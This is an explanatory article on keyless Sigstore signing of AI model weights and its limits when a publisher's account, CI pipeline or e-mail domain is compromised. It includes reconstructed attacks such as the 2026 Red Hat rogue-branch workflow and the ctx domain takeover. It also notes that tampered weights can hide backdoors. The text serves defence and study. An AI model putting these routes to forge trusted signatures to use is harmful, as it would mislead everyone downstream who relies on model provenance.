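# Keyless signing of AI models when the publisher's account or build pipeline is compromised

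## How keyless signing of a model works

Keyless signing lets the publisher of an AI model sign the model's files without keeping a long-term private key. In conventional digital signing, a publisher keeps a private key secret for years, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures made with it. In keyless signing, the publisher logs in to an account with a company such as Google or GitHub, and a certificate authority accepts the log-in as proof of identity. The publisher's software creates a temporary key, signs the files with it and then deletes it. Most keyless signing uses Sigstore, an open-source project that runs the certificate authority and a public log of signatures. Developers first used it for software packages, and since April 2025 they have also had a stable tool for signing model weights, the large files of numbers produced by training.

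The account takes over the key's role. A publisher can also give that role to an automated build pipeline, which has its own identity. An intruder who gains control of either can therefore sign as the publisher, and the signature will verify.

### What a signature on a model proves

Few users of an open model get it directly from the people who trained it. Google (2025) describes a typical chain in which one team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it and a third builds it into an application, with the files passing between them through model hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Someone who tampers with the files on the way can shift the model's behaviour slightly, add a backdoor that responds only to certain inputs or, in some file formats, plant code that runs when the model loads. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attackers have already exploited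 some of the weaknesses in this supply chain.

A signature lets the user detect any change made to a model's files, including by the hub that hosts them, between signing and checking. The signer computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and signs the hashes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), classes this as an integrity claim, in which a named identity vouches that a model has a given fingerprint. CoSAI considers the danger from a malicious hub "completely eliminated", which slightly overstates the protection, since a hub could still hand out an older signed version, or remove the signature and go unnoticed if the user doesn't check for one.

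The signature does not verify anything that happened before signing. CoSAI notes that it does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and in arguing for signing, Google explicitly assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. *Security model and considerations*, in the documentation for PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, says that a valid signature conveys "proof of access to that identity" while the package was built. Likewise, a signature on model weights can prove only that the signer had access to the identity, so a thief with access can produce the same proof as the owner.

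### Why long-lived keys are hard to keep

A conventional signing certificate typically lasts for years. According to Sigstore, the publisher must keep the private key secure and usable for that whole time, and must sign every file again before the certificate expires. If the key leaks, the thief has plenty of time to sign malicious files. The publisher can revoke the key by announcing that nobody should accept it any more, but this works only if the announcement reaches everyone who verifies signatures, and Sigstore judges that revocation scales badly. Google adds that the average developer does not want to manage keys or replace them after a compromise.

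Most developers already have an account with a large provider that puts effort into checking log-ins. Keyless signing relies on these checks through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a protocol by which one service proves to another who a user or an automated job is. Many "sign in with Google" buttons use the same protocol. The service that checks the user or job, called the identity provider, issues an ID token, a signed statement of identity that is valid for a short time.

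### From log-in to signature

Sigstore's *Overview* and Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* between them give the whole sequence. For a person at a keyboard it runs like this:

1. The signing tool opens a browser page. The signer logs in to the identity provider, which returns an ID token containing the signer's e-mail address.
2. The tool generates a key pair in memory. The private key never touches the disk, and Sigstore never receives it.
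3. The tool sends the ID token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs the subject field of the token with the private key and sends that signature along, which shows that the sender really holds the private key.
4. Fulcio looks up the identity provider's public keys, uses them to check the token, and then checks the sender's proof of possession.
5. Fulcio prepares a certificate that binds the public key to the e-mail address and records which provider vouched for it. Before issuing it, Fulcio submits a preliminary version to a public certificate log, receives a signed promise that the log will include it, and embeds the promise in the final certificate.
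6. The tool signs the model's hashes and destroys the private key.
7. The tool sends a record of the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's public, append-only log of signatures.

The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. The tool computes the hashes first and signs only the finished list, so the certificate doesn't need to last through the hashing, even for a model of a hundred gigabytes.

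A user who downloads the model a year later will find a certificate that expired long ago. Ordinary software would reject it, but Sigstore clients check whether the certificate was valid when the signer used it. This requires a trustworthy time for the signature. With the original version of Rekor, clients used the time at which the log accepted the entry. Sigstore's *Timestamps* notes that this time came from Rekor's internal clock and lay outside the tamper-evident part of the log, so it could change without detection. Rekor v2 returns no signed timestamps. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the signing tool now fetches one from a separate timestamp authority, which publishers can run themselves if they want some control over this part of the system.

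The verifying software checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the timestamp falls inside the 10-minute window, that the log contains the signature, and that the signature matches the files. It gets Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key through Sigstore's own update system, so publishers don't have to distribute keys. Signatures stay verifiable for as long as anyone wants to use the model, including any that an intruder made during those 10 minutes. For that case, Sigstore's *Security model* relies on people who watch the logs.

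### Signing and verifying a model directory

The tool for signing models is model_signing. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 in April 2025. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, advise publishers to sign during training and users to check the signature at every later hand-over: on upload to a hub, on deployment, and before anyone trains another model from the files.

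A model is usually a directory containing weights, often split across several files, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. Signing each file separately would let someone combine validly signed files from different versions. The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) instead puts one signature over a manifest, a list of every file with its hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a detached signature, meaning that it is stored in a separate file, so the publisher need not alter or repackage the model. In that file, the manifest is an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. An envelope around the statement adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds what the verifier needs, which for keyless signing is the certificate and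 the log entry.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) works through an example with Granite 3.2 2B Instruct, a small IBM language model from Hugging Face. With an invented signer, the two commands look like this:

```
model_signing sign granite-3.2-2b-instruct

model_signing verify granite-3.2-2b-instruct \
    --signature model.sig \
    --identity alice@example.org \
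    --identity_provider PROVIDER
```

The first command starts the browser login and writes the signature to a file, `model.sig`. The second command, where `PROVIDER` stands for the identity provider's web address, reports that verification succeeded. Red Hat's example then deletes one configuration file from the directory and verifies again. The tool now reports a signature mismatch, although the weights have not changed.

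Anyone who follows that example signs IBM's model with their own account and gets a valid signature, because the process doesn't check whether the signer made the model. Protection against impostors depends entirely on two values that the user enters at verification, the signer's identity and the provider that vouched for it. The user must name the provider because a second provider might issue a token for the same e-mail address. Sigstore's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), explains that verification has to be configured by hand because no sensible default exists, so the user has to learn the right values from somewhere else. IBM's *Signature verification* gives the values for its Granite models. The identity is `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, and the provider is a log-in service that IBM runs itself. A user who copied the values from an attacker's page would verify the attacker's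 model without any warning.

### When a pipeline signs

A browser log-in is suitable for signing an occasional release. For regular use, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that every machine-learning pipeline sign its models automatically, with a certificate tied to the identity of the developer or of the job that produced the model.

Such jobs usually run in a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, a set of automated jobs that test, build and release a project. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, offers a CI service called GitHub Actions, and most of its terms are also used elsewhere. A workflow is a file in the project's repository that lists one or more jobs and the events that start them, such as a new release, a set time of day, or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Each job runs on a runner, which is either a fresh virtual machine that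 GitHub supplies or a machine that the project hosts itself. A job consists of steps, some of which are scripts that the project's developers write. Other steps call an action, a reusable component, often from a third party, that does a routine task such as fetching the code or logging in to a cloud service. All the steps of a job share one runner and can pass data to each other.

A job in a workflow can obtain an ID token from GitHub with no log-in and no stored password. The token describes the job, including its repository, workflow file and branch, in fields that GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* sets out. The rest of the sequence is the same as for a person, except that Fulcio now writes a workload identity, the identity of an automated job, into the certificate. The model_signing documentation lists these forms (the organisation `example-lab` is invented):

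| Signer | Identity that the user names at verification |
|---|---|
| A person with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account | `alice@example.org` |
| GitHub Actions workflow | `github.com/example-lab/models/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main` |
| GitLab CI pipeline | `gitlab.com/example-lab/models//.gitlab-ci.yml@refs/heads/main` |
| Google Cloud service account | `SERVICE_ACCOUNT_NAME@PROJECT_ID.iam.gserviceaccount.com` |
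| Buildkite pipeline | `buildkite.com/ORGANIZATION_SLUG/PIPELINE_SLUG` |

The GitHub, GitLab and Buildkite identities are full web addresses, including the https prefix. The GitHub address lists the organisation, repository, workflow file and branch, in that order. If the same workflow runs on another branch, its address changes and verification against the expected address fails. GitHub also has two provider addresses, one for people who log in and one for Actions jobs, so the user has to know which kind of signer to expect. The documentation's list of providers omits IBM's log-in service, although IBM's instructions work with the tool's ordinary settings. A company that does not want to depend on the public service can point the tool at a private Sigstore installation.

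### Signing, trusted publishing and provenance

A job can also use an ID token to upload packages to a registry, which is called trusted publishing. On PyPI, a package's owner registers a particular workflow as its publisher. When that workflow has a release ready, it sends PyPI an ID token and receives an upload token that works for 15 minutes. This replaces the upload token that projects used to store in their CI settings, which a thief could use until somebody noticed. Trusted publishing only grants permission to upload, so a user who downloads the package has no signature to check unless the workflow also made one.

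A provenance attestation is a signed record of which repository, workflow and commit (a saved state of the code) produced a file. The workflow can sign it through Fulcio and Rekor, as already described. While a model signature in the OMS format covers a list of files and hashes, a provenance attestation covers how the files were produced, or in CoSAI's terms, the process and the inputs that generated the model.

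PyPI's *Introduction* to its attestations describes two kinds that a project can attach to each package file. A publish attestation proves that the file came through a specific trusted publisher. A provenance attestation points back to the source, using the format of SLSA, a framework for grading the security of build systems. Some AI projects already use these attestations. ONNX, an open format for exchanging models, uses them to tie its Python packages to its GitHub repository. The ONNX attestations cover the library's code, not the weights of models stored in the format. A separate project alongside model_signing provides a tool that generates SLSA provenance for weights.

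Even a plain keyless signature on weights shows which workflow signed them, because Fulcio copies details of the workflow from the ID token into the certificate. It does not show where the weights were trained, since a workflow that downloads finished weights and signs them gets the same sort of certificate as one that trained them. CoSAI therefore wants a signature at the end of training and an attestation at publication, because a malicious or compromised insider could alter the model in between.

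Each of these uses needs a token issued for the right recipient. An ID token's audience field identifies that recipient, so a token for Sigstore must list Sigstore there.

### Who signs models, and how

NVIDIA, the best-known adopter, signs with a private key instead of using the keyless route. Since March 2025 it has used the OMS format to sign every model that it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the private signing key and the public certificate that users download from NVIDIA to verify signatures. Control of an employee's Google or GitHub account would not in itself yield an NVIDIA signature, but the company still has to guard its key. It also signs just before publication, so an intruder who swapped the files before that step could presumably have them signed like any others.

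IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) that it offers on Hugging Face. Its verification instructions use the keyless method, in which users rely on an account, though IBM still labels the feature experimental. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, distributes a Granite model in its own packaging and tells customers to verify it against Red Hat's public key, so they rely on a stored key instead.

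Google's security team has prototyped a third arrangement with Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's hub identity, so authors have nothing new to learn. The hub becomes the identity provider, and its access rules determine who may sign in an organisation's name, so a stolen hub account would be enough to sign.

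Checking a model's signature is still largely voluntary for those who download it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, finds real adoption of signing among publishers but reports that verification at download remains manual. The closest it finds to automatic enforcement is a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. The add-on verifies a model's signature before a service that uses the model starts, but only if an administrator has labelled that service for checking.

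## Who can obtain a publisher's certificate, judged from the design

Even if every user checked every download, a signature would be only as reliable as Fulcio's procedure for deciding who gets a certificate. In Sigstore's security model, Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted identity provider as sufficient "proof of ownership" of the identity. It does not contact the publisher, keep a list of approved signers or receive the files. Anyone who can get a trusted provider to issue a token in the publisher's name can therefore get a certificate in that name, and the published specifications are enough to work out who can do this.

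### What Sigstore leaves to others

Sigstore's *Threat Model* is precise about the guarantee. As long as Sigstore and the provider are sound, a valid signature shows that the signer logged in with a particular identity, through a particular provider, at a particular time. It does not show that the signer was entitled to log in, that they should have signed those files, or that the files are any good. The document also works through what an attacker gains by taking over each part of the system:

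- With one account at an identity provider, the attacker can sign anything that users trust that account to sign.
- With the provider itself, the attacker can sign as anyone the provider vouches for.
- With Fulcio, the attacker can sign as any identity at any provider, until Sigstore uses its root keys to withdraw trust from Fulcio.

An account gives the attacker the least, but it is presumably the easiest of these to take over. It is also the one that Sigstore does nothing about beyond advising signers to turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a hardware token, besides the password. Fulcio can't require two-factor authentication because OIDC can't check whether an account uses it. Sigstore leaves account recovery to the identity provider.

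When a person signs, the certificate identifies them only by e-mail address. By default, Fulcio requires a token in which the provider states that it has verified the address, according to Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio*. Fulcio then copies the address, but no account number, into the certificate. If a publisher let its e-mail domain lapse and a stranger bought it, the stranger could probably open a new account with the old address at the same provider. Certificates issued to that account would have the same identity as the publisher's own.

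For browser log-ins, Sigstore runs a service called Dex, which accepts the log-in from Google, Microsoft or GitHub and issues the token that Fulcio reads. For signing, control of Dex would therefore be about as useful to an attacker as control of all three providers.

### How a job on GitHub gets its token

A job in GitHub Actions has no password, so access depends on which code can request an ID token. The workflow file must grant the `id-token: write` permission, which, according to GitHub, only lets a job fetch an ID token and gives it no write access to anything else. A publisher can grant this permission to a single job or to the whole workflow.

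GitHub then sets two environment variables that programs on the runner can read. One holds the address of GitHub's token service, and the other holds a temporary credential for using it. Code in the job sends the service a request with that credential and the audience it wants, and receives a signed token describing the job.

The permission to request a token applies to the whole job, not only to the signing step. A third-party action that formats release notes, or a script that a dependency runs during installation, can therefore request its own token without stealing anything from the signing tool.

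The audience field offers little protection on GitHub, because the code that requests the token chooses the audience. A publisher might grant a job permission to request tokens only so that it can log in to a cloud service, and code in that job could still obtain a token for Sigstore. On GitLab, by contrast, the pipeline's configuration file lists each token that a job will receive and fixes its audience in advance. PyPI warns in its documentation that attestations are no substitute for limiting who can trigger the publishing workflow.

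### Which details reach the certificate

The token has more than two dozen fields. Fulcio uses some of them only to validate the token, copies others into the certificate and ignores the rest. The main ones, according to GitHub's reference and the table of certificate fields that Sigstore maintains, are these:

| Field in GitHub's token | What it records | Where Fulcio puts it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The identity provider | Issuer |
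| `aud` | The intended recipient | Nowhere; Fulcio only checks it |
| `sub` | A summary, by default the repository plus the branch, tag or environment | Nowhere; the signing tool signs it to prove that it holds the private key |
| `repository`, `repository_id` | The repository's name and its permanent number | Source repository address and identifier |
| `ref`, `sha` | The branch or tag, and the commit | Source repository ref and digest |
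| `workflow_ref`, `workflow_sha` | The workflow file that started the run, and its version | Build configuration address and digest |
| `job_workflow_ref`, `job_workflow_sha` | The workflow file that defines the job, and its version | The certificate's identity; also build signer address and digest |
| `environment` | A label for where the job releases to, such as `production` | Deployment environment |
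| `event_name` | The event that started the run | Build trigger |
| `runner_environment` | Whether GitHub or the project hosts the runner | Runner environment |
| `run_id`, `run_attempt` | The run, and which attempt at it | Web address of the run |
| `check_run_id` | The exact job | Nowhere |
| `actor` | The account that started the run | Nowhere |

An investigator can learn the commit, the run and other details from such a certificate. A user who verifies a model with the model_signing command sees much less, because the command compares only the identity and the provider. Some of the details it ignores would help distinguish a genuine release from an intruder's.

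The certificate doesn't identify the job that requested it. GitHub (2025) added `check_run_id` in November 2025 because tokens previously had no field for the exact job, and Fulcio's table does not include the new field. Suppose a release workflow runs the tests in one job and signs the weights in another, and the publisher has granted the permission to the whole workflow. Code in the test job can then get a certificate with the same identity as the signing job's. The certificate also doesn't name the person who started the run, so an investigator has to follow the run's address back to GitHub to find out.

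The environment field could offer more protection, because project administrators can attach rules to an environment, such as requiring a named person to approve a job before it starts. The developer woodruffw (2024) asked Sigstore to record the environment, in the feature request *Fulcio certs*, so that the repository's owner could confirm that a release had passed such a rule. Another developer replied that this would be a nice way to enforce review by several people. A third pointed out that outsiders see only a label chosen by the producer. Sigstore's *Releases* lists the new field under version 1.8.0 of Fulcio, from November 2025. A certificate marked `production` doesn't show users that a release passed any check unless they also know which rules the publisher had set for that label and whether someone had switched them off that day.

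If an organisation gives up its GitHub name, someone else may also be able to register it and recreate the old repository. To deal with this, GitHub now puts permanent numbers for the owner and the repository into the `sub` field for every repository created after 15 July 2026. But Fulcio takes the certificate's identity from `job_workflow_ref`, which consists of names, rather than from `sub`, so the new format doesn't protect a user who checks only the identity. The permanent numbers appear elsewhere in the certificate, and a stricter verifier could compare them.

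### When a shared workflow signs

A reusable workflow is one that other workflows can call. An organisation might write one signing workflow for all its model repositories to call, which changes what the certificate records. In an example token from Sigstore's documentation, the repository `octo-org/octo-repo` calls the workflow file `oidc.yml`, which belongs to another repository, `octo-org/octo-automation`. The resulting certificate's identity is the address of `oidc.yml`, and the calling repository appears only in the source repository field.

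When callers sign through a shared workflow, the identity in the certificate doesn't distinguish one caller from another. If the workflow is open to the public, a stranger can call it from their own repository and get a certificate with the identity that the publisher's users expect. To reject that certificate, the verifier must also check the source repository, which the two values in the basic model_signing command don't cover.

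The shared workflow's jobs run on their own runners, separate from the caller's other steps, so a malicious dependency in the caller's test job cannot reach the token that the shared workflow uses. If the test job requests its own token, the resulting certificate will have a different identity. But the caller still chooses what to send to the shared workflow, so a workflow that receives finished weights and signs them will also sign altered weights.

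### Why every check passes

Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026) formally state the conditions for a verifier's decision in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*. Their system is for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, but a Sigstore verifier applies much the same conditions to model weights.

Let *d* be the hash of what the signer signed, *σ* the signature, *C* the certificate and *A* the set of identities the user trusts. The certificate contains a public key pk(*C*) and an identity id(*C*), and is valid from *t*₁ to *t*₂. The user accepts the files only if every condition in the table holds. The table separates two conditions that the paper combines, and adds Sigstore's check on the provider, iss(*C*). The last column covers the case where an intruder has run code inside the publisher's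 genuine signing job.

| Check | Condition | Result with the intruder's code in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | Verify(pk(*C*), *σ*, *d*) = true | Passes, because the tool hashed the files after the intruder altered them |
| Certificate chain | *C* leads back to Fulcio's root certificate | Passes, because Fulcio issued *C* |
| Identity and provider | id(*C*) ∈ *A*, and iss(*C*) is the expected provider | Passes, because the job does belong to that workflow and GitHub did issue the token |
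| Log entry | The proof that the log contains the signature is valid | Passes, because Rekor accepts any properly formed entry |
| Time | *t*₁ ≤ time of signature ≤ *t*₂ | Passes, because the signing took seconds |

The intruder can get a valid signature either by altering the weights before the publisher's own tool signs them or by requesting a token and running their own signing tool. Fotiou and colleagues likewise conclude that if an attacker has compromised an identity in *A*, all of their own system's conditions hold and the image goes into service. The researchers had moved key generation out of the pipeline to a separate, hardened service. This makes a key harder to steal, but an intruder who can request signatures from the service doesn't need to steal one.

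The conditions establish where a signature came from. The intruder's signature meets them because it did come from the publisher's workflow, not because any of them is badly designed.

### What SLSA's levels require

Stopping this attack requires keeping the intruder's code away from the release job, or at least away from the means of signing. SLSA, a framework for grading build systems, sets requirements for both. Its levels apply to provenance attestations, so a plain model signature has no SLSA level.

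SLSA's *Build* requires only that provenance exist at Level 1, where it may be unsigned. At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and generates and signs the provenance. This protects the files against tampering after the build. Defeating that protection takes a deliberate attack, but according to SLSA the attack "may be easy to perform". Level 3 adds protection during the build by requiring the platform to stop runs from influencing one another and to keep signing secrets away from any step the project defines.

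In a discussion of an attack on the TanStack packages in May 2026, SLSA breaks the isolation requirement into three rules:

- A build must not be able to insert false entries into a cache that another build uses, which is known as cache poisoning.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- A build must not be able to leave anything behind that affects the environment of a later build.

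The rule about secrets stops an intruder in the build from signing with their own tool. The other two rules block routes by which code from a less trusted job could enter the release job. The slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* suggest testing a design by asking whether an intruder with full control of a build job could still get an attestation that users would trust. The intruder could do so if signing happens inside the job, as it does when a GitHub workflow runs model_signing.

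SLSA describes the difference between Levels 2 and 3 in terms of whom the user trusts: every developer who can influence the pipeline at Level 2, and the platform at Level 3. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared reusable workflow, so in practice the user trusts whoever controls that workflow. This is still an improvement, because one workflow is easier to guard than hundreds.

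Level 3 doesn't protect against a bad input. If an attacker gets a malicious change into the source code, or into a library that the build openly uses, an isolated platform will still build the result and record it accurately. Level 3 also doesn't protect weights trained elsewhere from tampering before they are packaged. The platform records only the packaging job, which could meet every Level 3 rule even if an intruder on the training cluster had edited the weights.

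### Keyless signing compared with stored keys

The essay *signing is for the bad days* (2026) argues that a traditional signing key stored in the CI system is no safer than keyless signing. An attacker who copies the key needs nothing else to sign as the publisher. With keyless signing, the publisher's settings contain only the name of the expected identity, which is public. To misuse that identity, an attacker must run code inside the right job. The essay argues that this is harder than reading a store of secrets, but notes that attackers have since become good at it.

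The table compares the options, assuming that the attacker leaves Sigstore and the identity provider alone.

| Arrangement | What the attacker must control | How long a theft stays useful | What trace the signing leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyless, from a person's account | The account, or the signer's computer while they are logged in | A stolen token lasts minutes; a stolen log-in lasts until the owner or the provider shuts the thief out | Public log entry with the e-mail address and the provider |
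| Keyless, from CI | Code running in a job of the named workflow that has the token permission, or the power to change that workflow | A stolen token lasts minutes; a way into the pipeline lasts until somebody closes it | Public log entry with the repository, commit and run, plus GitHub's own record of the run |
| Long-lived key stored in CI | Code running in a job that receives the key, or the store of secrets | Until the key expires, or the publisher revokes it and users hear about it | No public trace; the thief can sign on another machine |
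| Key held offline | The device and the means to unlock it, or the files that the holder is about to sign | As long as the thief has the device or a copy of the key, until expiry or revocation | Only what the holder writes down |

The minutes in the third column make keyless signing look better than it is. A signature outlasts the token used to obtain it, and a thief may need only one signature on one popular model. An intruder who keeps control of the account or the pipeline can also get a new token at any time. The short lifetime helps most when the break-in is brief, because a thief who has ten minutes with a stored key can go on signing for years.

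Keyless signing also makes it easier to clean up after a break-in. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) gives logical rules that a program can use to trace how a break-in spreads through a software supply chain. Under these rules, a private key that was present on a compromised machine counts as compromised, as does any certificate signed with it, and any software that users validate with such a certificate counts as malicious. A publisher that had signed every model for three years with one such key would have to treat all of them as suspect. A keyless certificate covers only ten minutes of signing, and the log lists the signatures with their dates, so the publisher can narrow its search to the period of the break-in.

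The offline key has the weakest public trace, but a remote attacker cannot easily obtain it. Sigstore relies on offline keys for its own most important signatures. According to Sigstore, its root of trust can have five keys, held by people in different organisations and places, and changing the main keys beneath it requires three of the five. The scheme comes from The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates that assumes attackers will compromise some servers. *signing is for the bad days* explains that the one key that has to stay online can only confirm that existing information is still current, while adding or changing a package requires a key that an attacker on the server cannot reach.

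### The dispute over author-held keys

In 2026 this comparison became a public argument about npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. GitHub, which owns npm, had added several protections between March and July. One blocks important accounts from making changes for 72 hours after their e-mail address changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* summarises the reaction on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

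A commenter called lrvick wrote that he had bought the expired e-mail domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. A password reset would then have let him ship code to roughly 70,000 companies, and he didn't think a 72-hour wait would have made any difference. He wanted authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s, and complained that npm had rejected even optional support for this for a decade. Another commenter, acdha, replied that Linux distributions are safer because fewer people can push updates and each update is delayed before release. He wrote that a compromised build system will sign compromised packages too.

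They are talking about different attacks, and each is right about his own. Buying the domain gives the stranger the author's account but not the author's private key, so anyone who insisted on the old key would have rejected the stranger's package. Keyless signing from a person's account gives less protection against this attack, because the certificate identifies the signer only by the address that the stranger now owns. But a key doesn't help against a compromised pipeline that can reach it. acdha's reply doesn't apply to a key kept offline, because the pipeline can't use that key on its own.

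The person holding the offline key still needs a way to check the files before signing them. The author of a small package could rebuild it on a separate computer and compare the results, but nobody is likely to repeat a large training run to check its weights. The realistic option for weights is to compare their hashes with those recorded when training finished. This detects changes made in the release pipeline, but not changes made on the training cluster before the hashes were recorded. Without any such comparison, an offline key only adds a delay and a manual approval step.

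People may also fail to look after their keys. InfoQ notes that GitHub has favoured measures that need no effort from package authors, whereas author-side signing depends on that effort. PyPI's experience supports GitHub's caution. It used to accept signatures made with PGP, a long-established system of personal keys, but *signing is for the bad days* recalls that PyPI gave them up because almost nobody could verify them. However, that experience comes from huge numbers of volunteers. A company that releases a few models a year has staff and a budget, and should be able to keep a key in a safe.

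Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that well-protected registries don't make signatures unnecessary, because a registry's checks protect a file only while the registry is handling it. Files also travel through mirrors, company caches and memory sticks carried into isolated networks. Their examples include Hugging Face and its mirrors. This is a good reason for a publisher to sign its weights, but it applies equally to a keyless signature and to one made with a key kept in a safe, so it doesn't help to decide between them. Their analysis doesn't cover compromised builds.

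### Does logging stop a rogue insider?

An employee who can use the company's signing account or workflow can get a valid certificate and log entry without anyone else at the company agreeing, and users' software will accept the model. The design therefore does not support a claim Sigstore made for keyless signing when it announced version 1.0 of the model-signing tool in April 2025. Sigstore wrote that the public log helps with monitoring and so prevents a rogue insider from putting out models "as if they are signed by the company".

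The insider can't sign in secret with Sigstore, because the customer's software requires a log entry, and the company can find that entry. With a copied private key, the insider could sign a doctored model and send it to a single customer without leaving a record anywhere else. Sigstore's security model claims only that misuse can be detected, and it notes that Fulcio does not monitor the certificate log, so publishers have to check it for unauthorised certificates in their own names.

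Fotiou and colleagues note that if a monitor checks the log at intervals of length *T*, a malicious signature can go unnoticed for up to *T*. They suggest that users could refuse any file until its log entry has reached a certain age. This could stop users from accepting a malicious file, provided the waiting period is longer than *T* plus the time the company needs to recognise the problem and get the file blocked. Urgent fixes would have to wait just as long.

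Even if a company checks every log entry, it still has to be able to tell which ones are bad. If an insider signs a model that nobody planned to release, the company can detect this by comparing the log with its release schedule. But if an insider alters the weights shortly before a planned release and lets the normal workflow sign them, the log entry will match the schedule.

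## Case reports of hijacked accounts and identity providers

An outsider who takes over an employee's account gains the employee's permissions. On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish 96 malicious versions of 32 JavaScript packages on npm, all with valid provenance attestations. The packages contain code for a web console rather than model weights, but their attestations relied on GitHub's ID tokens and Fulcio, as does a GitHub workflow that signs weights.

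### The Red Hat compromise of June 2026

Early reports disagreed about how the attacker got the account. In *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised to Spread a Credential-Stealing Worm*, Makari, a researcher at the security company Aikido, reported only that someone had compromised the account. AlgeriaTech, a news site, blamed spearphishing (a deceptive message written for one person), citing Aikido. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* described the method as unknown.

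Red Hat's final bulletin, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), attributes the compromise to malware in an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. It dates the misuse of the account to 29 May, but the earliest malicious changes that outside researchers traced are from 1 June.

Two security companies reconstructed the attack, in Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) and BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026):

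1. The attacker used the account to push a new branch to one of three Red Hat repositories. The branch contained a workflow file with the same name as the real release workflow. The file told GitHub to run it on any push and gave its job permission to request ID tokens.
2. GitHub ran the workflow at once, and the job obtained an ID token.
3. The job exchanged that token for permission to upload to npm, through trusted publishing.
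4. For each package on a list, the job uploaded a new version containing malware that runs during installation, along with a provenance attestation.
5. The attacker deleted the branch. None of the nine branches that BoostSecurity timed lasted longer than 73 seconds.

GitHub blocked direct changes to the main branch, where a colleague had to review every change, but the attacker could publish from another branch because npm does not check which branch a release comes from. npm compares a token with the organisation, repository and workflow filename that the publisher has registered, and with an environment if the publisher has named one. BoostSecurity infers from the successful uploads that Red Hat had not named an environment. If Red Hat had named one, GitHub could have restricted releases to the main branch.

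The security company SafeDep compared the provenance of two consecutive versions of one package, `patch-client`. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* reports a single relevant difference:

| Recorded in the provenance | Clean version 4.0.3 | Malicious version 4.0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | `RedHatInsights/javascript-clients` | The same |
| Workflow file | `.github/workflows/ci.yml` | The same |
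| Event that started the run | A push | A push |
| Branch | `main` | `oidc-4d5900f3` |

npm's own verification command reports the malicious versions as verified. That result is correct as far as it goes, because the attestations truthfully record where the job ran. For one of the packages, Sigstore's public log still shows the name of a branch that existed for about a second.

The model_signing command compares the branch, so it would have rejected model weights signed from `oidc-4d5900f3` if the user expected `main`. To pass this check, the attacker would have needed to get a change past a reviewer and into `main`. A project with one developer has no reviewer, and a company that writes its own verification rule might accept any branch.

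SafeDep lists all 96 malicious versions, three for each package. Microsoft (2026) reports more than 90 and lists 95, omitting one that BoostSecurity also found. Wiz estimates the packages' normal downloads at about 80,000 a week, while Makari puts them at 116,991. Neither figure measures how many people installed a malicious version. Red Hat says that the packages exist only to build its own web console, that it released no new version of the console during the attack, and that none of its products contained the malware.

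The tokens' short life did little to limit the attack, because each run obtained a new one. The attacker published the malicious versions in three waves over about three and a half hours. When SafeDep wrote its report, the newest version of every affected package was still the one from the third wave, so a developer who upgraded to escape the malware would have installed it again. npm later withdrew those versions too.

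BoostSecurity saw the account still making changes nine and a half hours after the attack began. By then the attacker was also planting files in other branches, and those files would run malware when a developer opened the project in an editor or an AI coding agent. Removing packages from npm could not remove those files. Red Hat revoked the stolen credentials, isolated the affected computers and closed the incident on 17 June.

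The malware could also spread to other publishers. According to Microsoft, it stole the credential that a CI job uses to request ID tokens, and it could republish more packages with provenance obtained through Sigstore. If the malware ran in a genuine job, Fulcio would issue a genuine certificate and the signature would verify, although Microsoft calls this provenance forged.

### Takeover through an expired domain

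An attacker can take over an account without malware if its owner has let the account's e-mail domain lapse, because whoever buys the domain can receive the password resets. PyPI confirmed such a case in 2022, involving ctx, a small Python package whose owner had released nothing since 2014. According to Python Security's incident report, *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project*, someone tried to reset the owner's password on 10 May. Someone registered the expired domain on 14 May at 18:40 UTC. The password reset succeeded twelve minutes later, and the first malicious version appeared at 19:18. The account had no second factor.

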